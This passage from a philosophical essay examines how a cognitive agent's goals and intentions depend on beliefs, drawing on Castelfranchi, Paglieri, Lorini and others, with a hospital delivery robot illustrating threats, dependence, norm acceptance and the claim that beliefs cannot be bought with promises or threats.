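The generation rule covers only how a candidate goal forms. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, describe what happens to a goal afterwards. They postulate that a cognitive agent cannot activate, maintain, prefer, plan for or pursue any goal without relevant beliefs to support it. Castelfranchi (1996), in *Reasons*, had already given supporting beliefs a crucial role in processing goals and in revising them when the world changes.

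Standard BDI models use only a few such beliefs. An agent picks means that it believes will achieve its ends, and it can't rationally intend something that it believes is already true or impossible. Paglieri and Castelfranchi consider this list too short. Their own model has four stages, and at each stage certain beliefs help a goal forward or stop it:

| Stage | Beliefs that help | Beliefs that block | Result |
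|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | triggering, conditional | none | active goal |
| Evaluation | none | satisfaction, self-realisation, impossibility | pursuable goal |
| Deliberation | value, urgency | cost, incompatibility | chosen goal |
| Checking | means-end | incompetence, lack of conditions | executive goal |

The robot wants saline on ward 6 whenever the ward's stock is low. When a nurse reports that three bags are left, the robot comes to believe that this condition holds, and the goal becomes active. This is a conditional belief. If she had reported thirty bags, the goal would have stayed dormant. A triggering belief activates a goal by association. For example, an engineer might have linked the belief that an alarm is sounding directly to the goal of pulling over to the wall.

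At the evaluation stage, the robot drops the goal if it believes that the saline is already there (satisfaction), that it will get there without the robot's help (self-realisation), or that nothing can get it there (impossibility). If a porter mentions that he is taking a crate of saline up anyway, the robot forms a self-realisation belief, drops the goal and stays where it is.

If nobody says anything of the kind, the robot has to choose between carrying the saline and pursuing its other goals. It may believe that the trip would use too much battery, or that it can't take both the saline and the linen in one trip. Besides contradictions and competition for resources, Paglieri and Castelfranchi count *superfluity* as a form of incompatibility. Two goals are superfluous together when both are means to the same end, such as carrying the saline and calling a porter to carry it. Beliefs about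 value and urgency settle such conflicts. If the robot planned to take the linen first, it may change its mind when it learns that a patient needs the saline by noon.

The checking stage concerns whether the robot can act now. It must believe that it can carry the crate, that the lift is working, and that taking the lift is a way to reach ward 6. If it hears that the lift is out of order until eleven, delivering the saline remains its chosen goal, but it waits to act.

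Paglieri and Castelfranchi use this difference to define two sorts of intention. If p is the result the agent wants and A is the action that should bring it about, their definitions are:

An agent has a future-directed intention when p and A are both chosen and the agent believes that A is a means to p. A present-directed intention differs only in that A is executive.

An intention contains an end, an action and a belief connecting them, so another agent can undo the intention by changing that belief. If a cleaning robot persuades the delivery robot that the west lift no longer stops at the third floor, the delivery robot still has the goal of getting the saline to ward 6, but it loses its reason for taking the west lift and so drops that intention. Castelfranchi (2014), in *Intentions in the Light of Goals*, likewise holds that forming an intention depends strictly on specific sets of beliefs,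 including predictions and evaluations. A contribution to the *Proceedings of the Second Summer School on Argumentation* (2016) leaves out part of this structure when it summarises the model by equating an executable goal with an intention.

In the table, the evaluation stage contains only blocking beliefs, and a goal is pursuable if the agent has none of them. The robot can therefore pursue the delivery without believing that it is possible or still needed, as long as it doesn't believe that it is impossible or unnecessary. This is a problem for the double filter because someone can steer the robot by keeping it ignorant. For example, a porter who has already delivered the saline and wants the robot out of the stores for twenty minutes can achieve this by not telling it about the delivery. The belief filter can't catch this because it checks messages, and the porter hasn't sent one.

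Paglieri and Castelfranchi present the model as tentative. They doubt that the order of the stages is rigid, since an agent may plan before it deliberates, and they suggest that the sequence may be a tidy reconstruction of processes that run in parallel. They also ask whether every stage needs beliefs, because plain preferences might replace beliefs about value. If a robot puts saline before linen because it believes saline is more valuable, an outsider might change its priorities by arguing for clean sheets, but if it simply prefers saline, it has no belief for the argument to change.

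### Orders and lies

An order goes through the same filters as a request, but it also adds something, mostly beliefs about the sender. The robot may believe that the dispatcher is entitled to direct it, that he knows the state of the corridors better than it does, or that he will take it out of service if it refuses. Any of these beliefs could make complying serve one of the robot's goals. If a stranger sends the same words in the same tone, the robot does not comply, because it believes none of this about him.

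The obedient robot in the previous section already wants to carry out the dispatcher's orders, so its only protection is to check whether an order really came from him.

Even a robot with sensible goals may have only its belief filter to protect it from a lie. Suppose the cleaning robot wants the delivery robot out of the way and falsely reports that ward 2, at the far end of the building, has run out of saline. The cleaning robot has made no request for the delivery robot to weigh. The delivery robot doesn't adopt a goal from the cleaning robot either, because it already wants both wards to have saline, and the report activates that existing goal. Going to ward 2 seems obviously useful to the delivery robot, and it would be useful if the report were true.

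Lies of this kind are easiest to tell to an agent whose goals are stable and well known. Anyone who has watched the robot for a week knows that it responds quickly to news of a shortage. The specific goals that help it refuse other agents' errands also make its actions predictable to a liar.

### Threats and promises

In *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes*, Lorini, Troquard and colleagues use a logic of beliefs, goals and actions to show how threats and promises work. They distinguish three kinds of power an agent i can have over an agent j. With *persuasive power*, i can get j to believe something. With *influencing power*, i can get j to intend to do something or to refrain from it. With *dependence-based power*, i controls something j needs to achieve a goal. They prove that persuasive and dependence-based power can together produce influencing power.

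Their theorem about threats, without its time operators, is roughly:

> PersPower(i, j, "if j does b, then i does a") ∧ K_i BEL_j(Dep(j, i, ∼a, φ)) → InflPower(i, j, ∼b)

K_i means that i correctly believes what follows. Dep(j, i, ∼a, φ) means that j wants φ and that φ will come about only if i refrains from doing a. Suppose i correctly believes that j sees φ as depending on i's not doing a. Then if i can persuade j that doing b will lead i to do a, i can get j to refrain from b. In an example from Lorini and colleagues, one country is considering an embargo and wants to avoid a war, and another can persuade it that an embargo would bring an attack.

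In the hospital, i might be a porter and j the delivery robot. The porter tells the robot that if it uses the east lift during his linen round (b), he will lock the fire doors (a). The robot needs the doors open to get saline to ward 6 (φ), so if it believes him, it forms the intention to stay out of the east lift. The robot wanted the saline on ward 6 before the threat and still does, so the porter hasn't overwritten any goal. He has added two beliefs, or perhaps only one if the robot already knew it needed the doors open, and the robot has derived the new intention itself.

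A companion theorem covers cases in which j needs i to act. If j believes that its goal depends on i doing a, then i can get j to do b by persuading j that i won't do a unless j does b. For example, the porter offers to unlock the fire doors at night if the robot carries his linen. We would call this a promise, but the robot carries the linen because it believes he won't unlock the doors otherwise. If he were going to unlock them anyway, carrying the linen would not help the robot with the saline.

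Promises and threats are therefore hard to tell apart from the form of the reasoning alone. In *Social Mental Shaping*, Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2001) count the denial of future help as a threat, alongside future interference. Whether the porter's offer feels like a promise or a threat probably depends on whether the robot had been expecting him to unlock the doors. In either case, the goal filter tests only whether compliance would serve one of the robot's goals, given what the robot believes the porter will do.

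Lorini and colleagues' definition of power also suggests that an agent is harder to threaten if it keeps its goals private, even if it depends on others for everything it needs. On their definition, an agent has the power to achieve something only if it can choose an action that it correctly believes will achieve it. In their example, a person knows that there is treasure behind one of two doors but not which one. The person can open the right door, but doesn't have the power to get the treasure. A porter who doesn't know what the robot wants is in much the same position. One of his possible threats would probably work, but he can't tell which, so he has no influencing power over the robot in this sense.

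But the theorems make compliance look more automatic than it is. They assume that j will keep wanting φ, and the logic has no stage at which j could decide that φ is no longer worth what is demanded in return. In Paglieri and Castelfranchi's model, a threat that passes both filters produces only a candidate goal. The threat also gives the robot a belief about cost, which it considers during deliberation. If the porter demands that it carry linen all night in return for one open door, the robot may let a nurse fetch the saline.

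### Dependence and power

The porter has his hold over the robot because it needs the doors. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, define this relation for a task τ, which is again a pair of an action and a goal:

> ObjDep(i, j, τ) = LoPow(i, τ) ∧ Pow(j, τ)

Agent i objectively depends on agent j for τ if i lacks the power to carry out τ and j has that power. Power here means a high probability of success, and the dependence holds only in a given context and at a given time. Social psychologists use a similar idea in interdependence theory, where one party has power over another if the second needs things from the first that it cannot get elsewhere (Pratto, 2020).

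How much power someone has over the robot depends on who else could help it. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish OR-dependence, in which an agent needs any one of several others, from AND-dependence, in which it needs all of them. Suppose three porters each have a key to the fire doors. If one demands too much, the robot can go to another. But if the doors have three locks and each porter has the key to only one, the robot has to satisfy all three, so each can demand a lot.

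The robot can also depend on someone it has never dealt with. In the lecture, Castelfranchi points out that if A depends on B for an action, and B depends on C to perform it, then A depends on C. If the porter has to collect his key from the security desk each evening, whoever sits at the desk has power over the robot's night deliveries, perhaps without knowing that the robot exists.

However, someone can influence the robot only if it believes that it depends on them. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this subjective dependence, and they separate two mistakes that can produce it where no objective dependence exists. An agent may think that it lacks a power it has, or credit another agent with a power that agent doesn't have. If the robot's door code works at night but the robot believes it doesn't, it will carry linen for a porter whose help it doesn't need. When it discovers that the code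 works, it gains autonomy without any new equipment. Conversely, a robot that is unaware of a real dependence is protected from influence for a while. If it hasn't heard about the night locks, it will ignore a threat to leave them shut until it reaches a locked door.

There are two ways to gain power over the robot. One is to control something it needs, and the other is to make it believe that you do. Judging evidence well protects the robot against the second but not the first. If the porter really has the only key and will leave the doors locked unless the robot carries his linen, the robot is right to believe him, and right that carrying the linen will serve its goal of getting saline to ward 6. Both filters work as Castelfranchi designed them, and the robot still carries linen every night for a month.

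The double filter ensures that other agents' wishes affect the robot only when it has a reason to comply. But other agents partly control what reasons the robot has, so the filter can't ensure that those reasons are good for the robot to have. This seems to me the filter's most important limit. Castelfranchi acknowledges it, and has held since the 1990s that dependence and power relations restrict an agent's autonomy.

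The robot would be better off with another key, or with something the porter needs in return. Falcone and Castelfranchi's measure of an agent's negotiating potential counts the agents who could do what it needs and who also depend on it for something, giving each more weight the more able both sides are to deliver. If the porter can't finish his round without the robot, he can't easily refuse to unlock a door for it. Castelfranchi (2015), in *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions*, is less hopeful, and holds that power left to its own dynamics necessarily tends towards inequality. "Necessarily" seems too strong if agents often depend on each other, but the tendency is easy to explain, since a porter who collects favours from one robot can use them to acquire things that other robots need.

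### How an agent accepts a norm

Norms are the case that Castelfranchi and his colleagues worked out most formally. A hospital might have a rule that robots keep out of the ward corridors after ten at night. In their 1998 paper on norm acceptance, Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum distinguish recognising a norm, accepting it as a goal and complying with it, which we tend to run together when we say that someone follows a rule. A robot could recognise the hospital's rule without accepting it as a goal, or accept it and still not comply.

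Before the robot accepts a command as a norm, it considers the issuer's authority, the scope of that authority and the issuer's motives. Suppose the cleaning contractor announces that all robots must keep out of the east lift between two and three. The robot checks whether the contractor has any authority in the hospital, whether that authority extends to delivery robots and lifts, and whether the contractor made the rule for the hospital's benefit rather than its own convenience. If any answer is no, the robot doesn't believe there is a norm. It still believes that the contractor wants the lift, and it can treat the announcement as an ordinary request.

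If the announcement passes, the robot believes that the norm exists and applies to it. This belief alone doesn't give it a new goal. Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum's formulas for acceptance follow the pattern of the goal generation rule, with compliance as the means. In outline, if n is the state in which x does what the norm requires:

> x believes that the norm applies to it ∧ GOAL_x(q | r) ∧ BEL_x(INSTR(n, q)) → x accepts n as a goal, for as long as it has q and r holds

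The existing goal q could be almost anything. One robot might obey a norm against entering the corridors at night to avoid being taken out of service, while another might obey it because it wants the patients to sleep. Both behave the same way until the night supervisor goes on leave. The first robot then stops believing that compliance serves its goal and drops the norm, while the second keeps following it. A hospital that wants its rules followed when nobody is watching therefore has reason to care why its robots accept them.

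An accepted norm is only one of an agent's goals. If ward 6 urgently needs saline at eleven at night, the robot may use the corridor even though it accepts the norm against doing so. It may also conform to a norm it has never accepted, simply because it spends every night on the charger. We therefore can't infer from its behaviour whether it accepts a norm. Castelfranchi and Falcone list norm autonomy as a separate form of autonomy, and an agent has some room to exercise it because it can recognise a norm without accepting it and accept a norm without complying.

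One might object that this account gets norms wrong, because someone who accepts a rule only because it serves some other purpose is treating it as advice. Many people keep a promise or stop at a red light because they think they ought to, without asking what they will gain. Castelfranchi can reply, as he could about altruism, that q may be the goal of respecting legitimate norms. But the goal filter of a robot with this goal protects it as little as the obedient robot's does.

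The law-abiding robot is still better off than the obedient one because it has a more demanding belief filter. Besides believing that the dispatcher has given an order, it has to believe that he was entitled to give it to this robot and had a proper reason. If the dispatcher tells it to park in front of a fire door so that he can use the bay, it can refuse. It therefore meets the condition suggested earlier for autonomy from the dispatcher, which is that his wanting something is not enough by itself to make the robot see it as serving a goal. How well this protects the robot depends on how well it can judge authority and motives, since a dispatcher who can pass off his own convenience as hospital policy will find it just as useful as the obedient robot.

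### Does all influence go through beliefs?

Castelfranchi claims that outsiders can affect an agent's goals only through its beliefs. The open radio port described earlier is an obvious exception. But we can take his claim as a specification for engineers, in which case a hacked robot fails to meet the specification but doesn't refute it. Nobody chose the architecture of people, so when the claim is applied to them, it is empirical and needs evidence.

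Castelfranchi notes that an agent may rely on what another is going to do anyway, without trying to influence it. For example, a porter who knows that the robot goes to ward 2 at noon can slip an envelope under its linen. The envelope arrives without any change in the robot's goals, and perhaps without any change in its beliefs. Such cases aren't real exceptions to the double filter, because it isn't meant to prevent them.

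Emotion is a more serious difficulty for Paglieri and Castelfranchi's postulate. If emotional arousal can activate a goal with no supporting belief, the postulate is false as it stands, and a frightening noise or a kind voice might change what someone wants without passing the belief filter. They list goal activation through arousal among the open issues for their model, and Castelfranchi explicitly sets emotion aside in his diagram of where to act on another's mind.

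Influence may also run from goals to beliefs. *The role of goals in belief selection* (2009) proposes that when an agent has no more reason to accept one belief than another, its desires and goals may decide which it accepts. Suppose the delivery robot receives two equally credible reports, one that the east lift is working and one that the west lift is. It might believe the report that would get the saline to ward 6 sooner. A deceiver who understood this would need only evidence as good as an honest sender's, as long as the lie suited the robot's goals better than the truth. The robot's goals would then help the lie pass the filter that was supposed to stop it, but Castelfranchi's claim survives because the deceiver still acts on the robot's beliefs.

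### Roles and relationships

Panzarasa and colleagues think the standard BDI model makes agents too solitary, because it treats their mental states as if they all came from within. They use *social mental shaping* to mean the ways roles, relationships and other agents add to or change an agent's beliefs, desires, goals and intentions, or give it new reasons to keep them. They argue that Castelfranchi's notion of social commitment, in which one agent commits itself to another to do something, leaves out a good deal, since an agent can be persuaded by someone to whom it has made no commitment.

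They define a role as a set of mental attitudes that an agent may take on by occupying it. Someone who becomes a secretary acquires beliefs about how the office works, expectations about what the boss will want and how the boss will react, and goals such as drafting routine letters. The secretary may adopt the goal of fulfilling the boss's goals when required, even before anyone has been appointed as boss.

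This last case doesn't fit Castelfranchi's definition of goal adoption, which requires a belief that another agent has the goal. There is no boss yet, so nobody has the goal. Castelfranchi could perhaps say that the secretary has accepted a conditional goal, to do what the boss wants if there is one, and that this goal serves an earlier one such as keeping the job. That seems reasonable, but it changes what the goal filter checks. The secretary examines the role once and takes on everything that comes with it, including duties they might have refused if asked to do them one at a time. A delivery robot that becomes the night courier to get a door code is in the same position, because it may take on twenty goals after considering only the code.

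The contents of a role can then conflict with what the agent wanted before. Panzarasa and colleagues describe a manager who believes in a relaxed, participative style but whose role calls for a formal, directive one. The manager already has both sets of goals and has to resolve the conflict between them. In Paglieri and Castelfranchi's terms, the manager resolves this conflict during deliberation, after the role's goals have become active. A role can therefore shape an agent's goals without each goal passing through the goal filter, even if the agent had a good reason for taking the role.

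Panzarasa and colleagues describe the structures through which the social environment affects an agent, and set aside why and when the agent adopts an attitude. Their framework therefore doesn't show that the double filter is wrong. Someone could accept the whole framework and add that each role has to pass a double filter at the start.

Besides authority, a disposition to help, persuasion and threats, they list trust, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that all influence goes through beliefs. In trust, an agent adopts another's attitude merely from confidence in that agent and "without any critical scrutiny". A robot that takes over the dispatcher's goals in this way does not seem to check whether they serve its own. Castelfranchi could answer that the robot implicitly believes that whatever the dispatcher wants will turn out to be useful, and Paglieri and Castelfranchi's postulate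 does allow beliefs to support goals implicitly. But if we may credit an agent with such a belief whenever it picks up a goal from someone else, no case could count against the claim. To keep the claim testable, we would need an independent sign of the belief. For instance, the robot should stop taking over the dispatcher's goals once it has evidence that they no longer help its deliveries.

Panzarasa and colleagues also allow an agent to adopt another's attitude in exchange for something it wants. They apply this to mental attitudes in general, which include beliefs. If they are right, the porter with the only key could demand that the robot believe the east lift is broken, just as he can demand that it carry his linen. The robot's dependence on him would then let him influence its beliefs as directly as its goals, and its belief filter would protect it from him no more than its goal filter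 does.

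## Why beliefs cannot be bought with promises or threats

According to Castelfranchi, the porter cannot get what he demands, because the robot can carry linen in return for an open door but can't believe that the east lift is broken in return for one. You cannot change what others believe with promises or threats, a principle he called the non-negotiability of beliefs, or Pascal's law, in 1995.

If someone offered you £1,000 to believe that it was raining while you were looking out at a dry street, you could put on a raincoat, tell everyone that it was raining and even bet on it, but you still wouldn't believe it. The offer would give you a good reason to want the belief, but it wouldn't help you form it.

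We can set out an argument for the law like this:

1. A promise or threat tells an agent what it will gain or lose by doing something.
2. This can make doing it worthwhile, given the agent's goals.
3. A cognitive agent comes to believe a proposition only because of something it takes to show that the proposition is true.
4. What an agent would gain or lose by believing a proposition does not show that the proposition is true.
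5. So promising to reward an agent for a belief, or threatening to punish it for lacking one, cannot by itself produce the belief.

Castelfranchi and Marco Guerini distinguish threats, which make the agent choose between two losses, from promises, which let the agent choose between gaining something and missing out on it. Step 4 covers both.

Promises change some beliefs. If the porter promises to unlock the fire doors at ten, the robot may believe that they will be open at ten, because his promise is evidence of what he will do. The law is about promises offered as a reward for holding some other belief. Even then the offer may be evidence, though often against the belief. If a porter offers to pay the robot to believe that the east lift is broken, he probably wants the lift to himself, so it probably works. In odd cases, the payment makes the belief true. If someone offers you £1,000 for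 believing that you will be £1,000 richer tomorrow, you will be right if you believe it, so step 4 fails for beliefs of this kind.

For many purposes, the porter doesn't need the robot to believe that the east lift is broken. He can pay the robot to stay out of the lift and to tell the nurses that the lift is broken. But the robot would still know that the lift works, and might use it if a patient urgently needed saline. If the robot believed the lift was broken, that belief would affect every plan involving the lift, including plans the porter doesn't know about, so the law protects the robot's goals as well as its beliefs.

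### Pascal's wager and deciding to believe

This law's name may seem strange, because Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician it is named after, argued that we should believe in God because of what we stand to gain. In his wager, believers win infinite happiness if God exists and lose little if God does not. The expected gain is therefore infinite as long as the probability that God exists is above zero. The philosopher Thomas Kelly calls the wager perhaps the best-known application of the idea that a belief's expected consequences bear on whether it is rational to hold it.

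But Pascal did not think the argument would produce the belief. As Barcz (2023) explains in *Zakład Pascala a filozofia umysłu*, Pascal imagines an unbeliever for whom accepting the wager is not enough to bring belief. He advises such a person to act as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief comes. The wager therefore gives the unbeliever a reason to act in ways that may later lead to belief.

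In "Deciding to Believe" (1970), Bernard Williams argued that our inability to believe at will, unlike our inability to blush at will, is more than a contingent fact about our psychology. To believe something is to take it to be true. If I could acquire beliefs at will, I could do so whether or not they were true, and I would know this. I would then have to regard a belief as my view of how things are while knowing that I had acquired it regardless of how things are. Ward Jones also holds that a constraint on how we can explain our own beliefs severely limits practical arguments such as Pascal's wager, and suspects that Pascal recognised this.

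Jonathan Bennett replied to Williams in "Why Is Belief Involuntary?" (1990) by imagining a community called Credam, whose members can will themselves into a belief and then forget that they did so, after which the belief seems to them like any other. If Credam is possible, Williams has shown only that we cannot believe at will and remain aware of it. An engineer could easily build a robot that adopts a belief in exchange for a reward and then erases the record of the exchange. But the robot would then see people getting out of the east lift, and to keep the belief it would have to erase or discount that as well. Williams made much the same point about a man who wants a hypnotist to convince him that his drowned son is alive. So many of the man's other beliefs could lead him back to the truth that there is no obvious end to what he would have to forget.

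### Can money be a reason to believe?

Some philosophers think that rewards can be reasons for belief even if we have trouble responding to them. In Andrew Reisner's example, you have seen Augustus's tomb in Rome, and a millionaire offers you half his fortune if you believe that it is in Stockholm. According to Gava's *Reisner and the wrong kind of reasons*, Kelly and Nishi Shah hold that such an offer is no reason at all for the belief. Reisner calls this view strict evidentialism and rejects it.

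Castelfranchi's law could hold even if Reisner is right. Perhaps you ought to believe that the tomb is in Stockholm, much as you perhaps ought to be calmer than you are, but it doesn't follow that the millionaire can make you believe this by offering you money.

Susanna Rinard's "Believing for Practical Reasons" (2019) is a stronger challenge, because it concerns the reasons for which we believe things. She concedes that nobody can believe without evidence, but evidence might help bring about a belief without being the believer's reason for it. The delivery robot, for example, needs a charged battery to get to ward 6, but the charged battery isn't its reason for going. Suppose the sky is grey, you can't quite see whether it is raining, and the £1,000 tips you into believing that it is. On Rinard's view, the grey sky could make the belief possible while the money is your reason for it.

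If this can happen, step 3 of the argument is too strong. The law would still hold for the dry street but might fail where an agent's evidence is mixed, as it often is. Pascal Engel resists the comparison with action behind such views, denying that we can weigh the aim of belief against other aims as we weigh goals when deciding what to do. If he is right, money can't outweigh truth in forming a belief, since the two never compete. His view seems to describe careful believers well, but it leaves open what happens in less careful ones.

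### Beliefs before desires

Researchers who build formal models of agents have to decide how beliefs and goals constrain each other. As da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi explain in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2010), Bratman proposed an *asymmetry thesis*, on which beliefs and actions differ in how far they are under direct voluntary control. The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff extended it to beliefs and goals. In the notation used earlier, their requirement is:

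> GOAL_x(p) → ¬BEL_x(¬p) must always hold
>
> GOAL_x(p) → BEL_x(p) need not hold

The robot may have the goal of getting saline to ward 6 by noon without believing that it will succeed, but not while believing that the saline won't be there by then.

This falls short of Pascal's law, because the first line rules out a combination of goal and belief but leaves open which one the agent should give up. Suppose the robot wants the saline delivered by noon and then learns that every lift is out of order. It can restore consistency by dropping the goal or by deciding that the lifts must be working after all.

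The way Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's own model updates beliefs rules out the second response. The agent assigns each state of affairs a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. When it hears a report, it calculates new degrees from the old ones, the content of the report and how far it trusts the source. The calculation doesn't take into account how much the agent would like the report to be true. In their example, Dr Gent would like to present a conference paper without paying the registration fee, which they treat as a perfectly rational desire with a strength of 0.75. He is also certain that the organisers won't allow it, so it can't become one of his goals. A reward could raise the desire to full strength without making him any less certain that the organisers will refuse.

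The BOID architecture makes the same choice by ranking kinds of rule. The original version, as Pandzic, Broersen and Aarts (2022) describe it in *BOID*, combines rules for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires to work out what an agent should do next. It applies the rules in order of priority and skips any whose conclusion contradicts an earlier one. *The role of goals in belief selection* takes an example from the philosopher Richmond Thomason, in which an agent believes that it is going to rain and that rain will make it wet, but doesn't want to get wet. A *realistic* agent applies its beliefs first, concludes that it will get wet, and skips the desire. An agent that applied the desire first would conclude that it will stay dry, which is wishful thinking.

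In a realistic BOID agent, every belief outranks every desire, however strong the desire is, so no sum of money can make a desire override a belief. Pascal's law therefore holds in this agent, but only because the designer chose that order. The same program would violate the law if desires ranked first.

### When goals may break a tie

*The role of goals in belief selection* gives goals only a small role, since they may break ties between beliefs but may not generate new ones. The paper's main example is a politician who wants to be re-elected. He believes that liberal policies reduce unemployment, that public spending reduces it too, and that lower unemployment wins elections. Then someone he trusts convinces him that liberal policies will not get him re-elected. He has to give up either his belief that liberal policies reduce unemployment or his belief that lower unemployment wins elections,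 and nothing favours one over the other.

The politician would like to keep believing in liberal policies, but the paper argues that this would be wishful thinking. He has nothing left to try if he stops believing that lower unemployment wins elections. If he keeps that belief, he will increase spending, which will get him re-elected if he is right and only disappoint him if he is wrong. He should therefore keep the belief, because it leaves him a way to reach his goal. This reasoning assumes that his beliefs don't affect the facts, which would be false if voters rewarded a confident candidate.

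The paper's formal definitions fit this argument badly. They define a wishful thinker as an agent that picks the beliefs with the best possible outcome. Under this rule, the politician should keep believing that lower unemployment wins elections, which is also the conclusion of the informal argument. By the paper's calculation, the politician should make the opposite choice under a cautious rule that compares worst outcomes.

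Tie-breaking also makes bribery possible. In its most general form, the model lets the desires an agent satisfies depend in any way on what it believes and what is true, so a payment for holding a belief could count. If the robot has two equally credible reports about the east lift, the porter could then pay it to believe the one he prefers. The bribe would fail if the robot could suspend judgement until someone checked the lift, an option the paper sets aside.

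### Buying a belief indirectly

Even a realistic agent can act to change its own beliefs. If someone offers the robot a door code for believing that the east lift works, the goal generation rule produces a new candidate goal of having that belief. The robot can then look for ways to achieve it.

One way is to choose its evidence. Suppose the robot believes anything that it considers at least 70% probable, and considers it 60% probable that the lift works. It can ask either of two porters. The careful one always reports correctly, so there is a 60% chance that his answer will give the robot the belief. The careless one is right whenever the lift works, but when it is broken he still says that it works half the time. The chance that he says it works is therefore

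> 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

and if he does, the robot's probability that the lift works rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, which is enough for belief. By asking the careless porter, the robot raises its chance of earning the door code from 60% to 80%. It knows how careless he is, makes no mistake in its reasoning and has nothing to forget. On average its confidence doesn't even rise, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 is still 0.6. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion" (2011) analyses how one person can use this effect on another by designing the evidence they see.

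Strictly, Pascal's law survives, because the door code only gave the robot a reason to talk to a particular porter. But the law protects the robot less than it first appears to. We can't avoid this by stopping goals from guiding the search for evidence, because on Castelfranchi's view guiding that search is what goals are for. *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge* (Castelfranchi, 2016) describes information as a resource that agents seek and buy for the sake of their goals. Normally the robot wants to know whether the lift works, so the careful porter is more useful. The door code makes the careless porter more useful because it rewards only one of the two answers.

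Pascal's advice to act as believers do is another indirect route, and there is some evidence that it works. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a dull task and then paid some of them to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. Festinger argued that saying something you don't believe creates an uncomfortable tension, or dissonance, which you can relieve by changing your mind. Students who received $20 already had a good enough reason for saying it. If this is right, paying someone to act against their beliefs can change those beliefs, but a small payment works better than a large one.

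Festinger's explanation is now in some doubt. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment in 39 laboratories, in which students wrote essays against their own views. Contrary to dissonance theory, how free the students felt to refuse made no significant difference to their later attitudes. But those who wrote against their views shifted towards the essay's position, compared with those who wrote about something neutral. Pascal's advice may therefore work, even if Festinger's theory does not explain why.

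### Believing what you like

Fabio Paglieri's contribution to AISB's *Agents that Want and Like* (2005) models wishful thinking as a matter of degree. He separates data, which an agent has merely stored, from beliefs, which are data it has accepted. Goals affect this process in two places. They determine which data are *relevant*, and so which the agent looks at. They can also make a datum *likeable*, which means that its being true would directly fulfil one of the agent's goals. In his examples, c is a datum's credibility and l its likeability, both between 0 and 1:

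| Agent | Accepts a datum if |
|---|---|
| Tolerant full realist | c > 0.5 |
| Prudent open-minded realist | c > 0.6 |
| Wishful thinker | c > 0.8 × (1 − l) |

The prudent realist ignores likeability when deciding whether to accept a datum, but counts it when deciding how strongly to believe it. The wishful thinker accepts a datum with a likeability of 0.1 only if its credibility is above 0.72, but accepts one with a likeability of 0.9 if its credibility is above 0.08.

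Suppose the robot very much wants saline on ward 6 and hears a rumour, with a credibility of 0.3, that the saline is already there. Both realists reject the rumour. If the rumour's likeability is 0.9, the wishful thinker accepts it and cancels the delivery. The more important the delivery is to the wishful thinker, the more easily it believes that the delivery is unnecessary.

Paglieri thinks that likeability can sometimes be useful, for instance by keeping up an agent's confidence when the evidence is discouraging. He also cites Ziva Kunda's 1990 review of motivated reasoning, which found that people reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can construct a justification for them. This limit on wishful thinking would explain why even an optimist who wants rain doesn't believe it is raining while looking at a dry street.

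Promises can influence a wishful thinker, but only when the reward depends on the facts rather than on what it believes. If the porter promises the robot a door code if the saline is in fact on ward 6, the robot has a new reason to want it there, and a wishful robot will accept weaker evidence that it is. People who bet on a horse or own shares in a company are in a similar position, since the payment depends on the truth of what they would like to believe. Promising the code for *believing* that the saline is on ward 6 would not make the rumour more likeable, because the code would not depend on the saline being there.

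### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983) complicates the idea that promises can influence goals directly but beliefs only indirectly. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check at midnight whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, but the rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would penalise you for not drinking.

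In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you get $1 million if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You would gladly drink it if drinking earned the money. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. Kavka concluded that reasons for acting constrain our intentions as evidence constrains our beliefs.

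Paglieri and Castelfranchi's definition of intention gives the same result. To intend to drink for the money, you would have to believe that drinking is a means of getting it, but you know it isn't. The goal generation rule gives you the goal of *intending* to drink, but not the goal of drinking, just as the offer of £1,000 gives you the goal of believing it is raining.

A reward can therefore fail with intentions too, and it matters what the reward is for:

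| The reward is for | Belief | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Having the attitude | fails | fails |
| What the attitude is about | sways only a wishful thinker | works |

Beliefs and intentions are alike in the first row, so Pascal's law also applies to intentions. They differ in the second row. Paying someone to drink the toxin gives them a good reason to intend to drink it, but promising someone money if it rains gives them no good reason to believe that it will.

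Some goals cannot be bargained away either. In his 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi calls these goals un-negotiable, because the agent will not give them up for anything in exchange. He adds that the value of a goal is sometimes felt, as with thirst, and that argument may then not change it. A robot that will never block a fire door has an un-negotiable goal, and it would refuse the porter's offer because nothing he has is worth enough to it. Beliefs are different, because the robot cannot adopt one in return for his offer even when the offer is worth more than enough to it.

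In "Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle" (1998), David Gauthier disputes Kavka's conclusion. He argues that it can be rational to form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it, because someone who does both ends up better off than someone who does neither. A designer could apply this principle by building a robot that never reconsiders an intention. The robot would know at midnight that it was going to drink, so it could sincerely intend to, and it would get $1 million for a day out of service. If Gauthier is right, rewards can induce intentions after all, and beliefs again differ from intentions in this respect. Making the robot equally stubborn about its beliefs would do it much more harm, because to go on believing that the east lift was broken, it would have to ignore what it saw every time it passed.

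## How an agent decides what to believe

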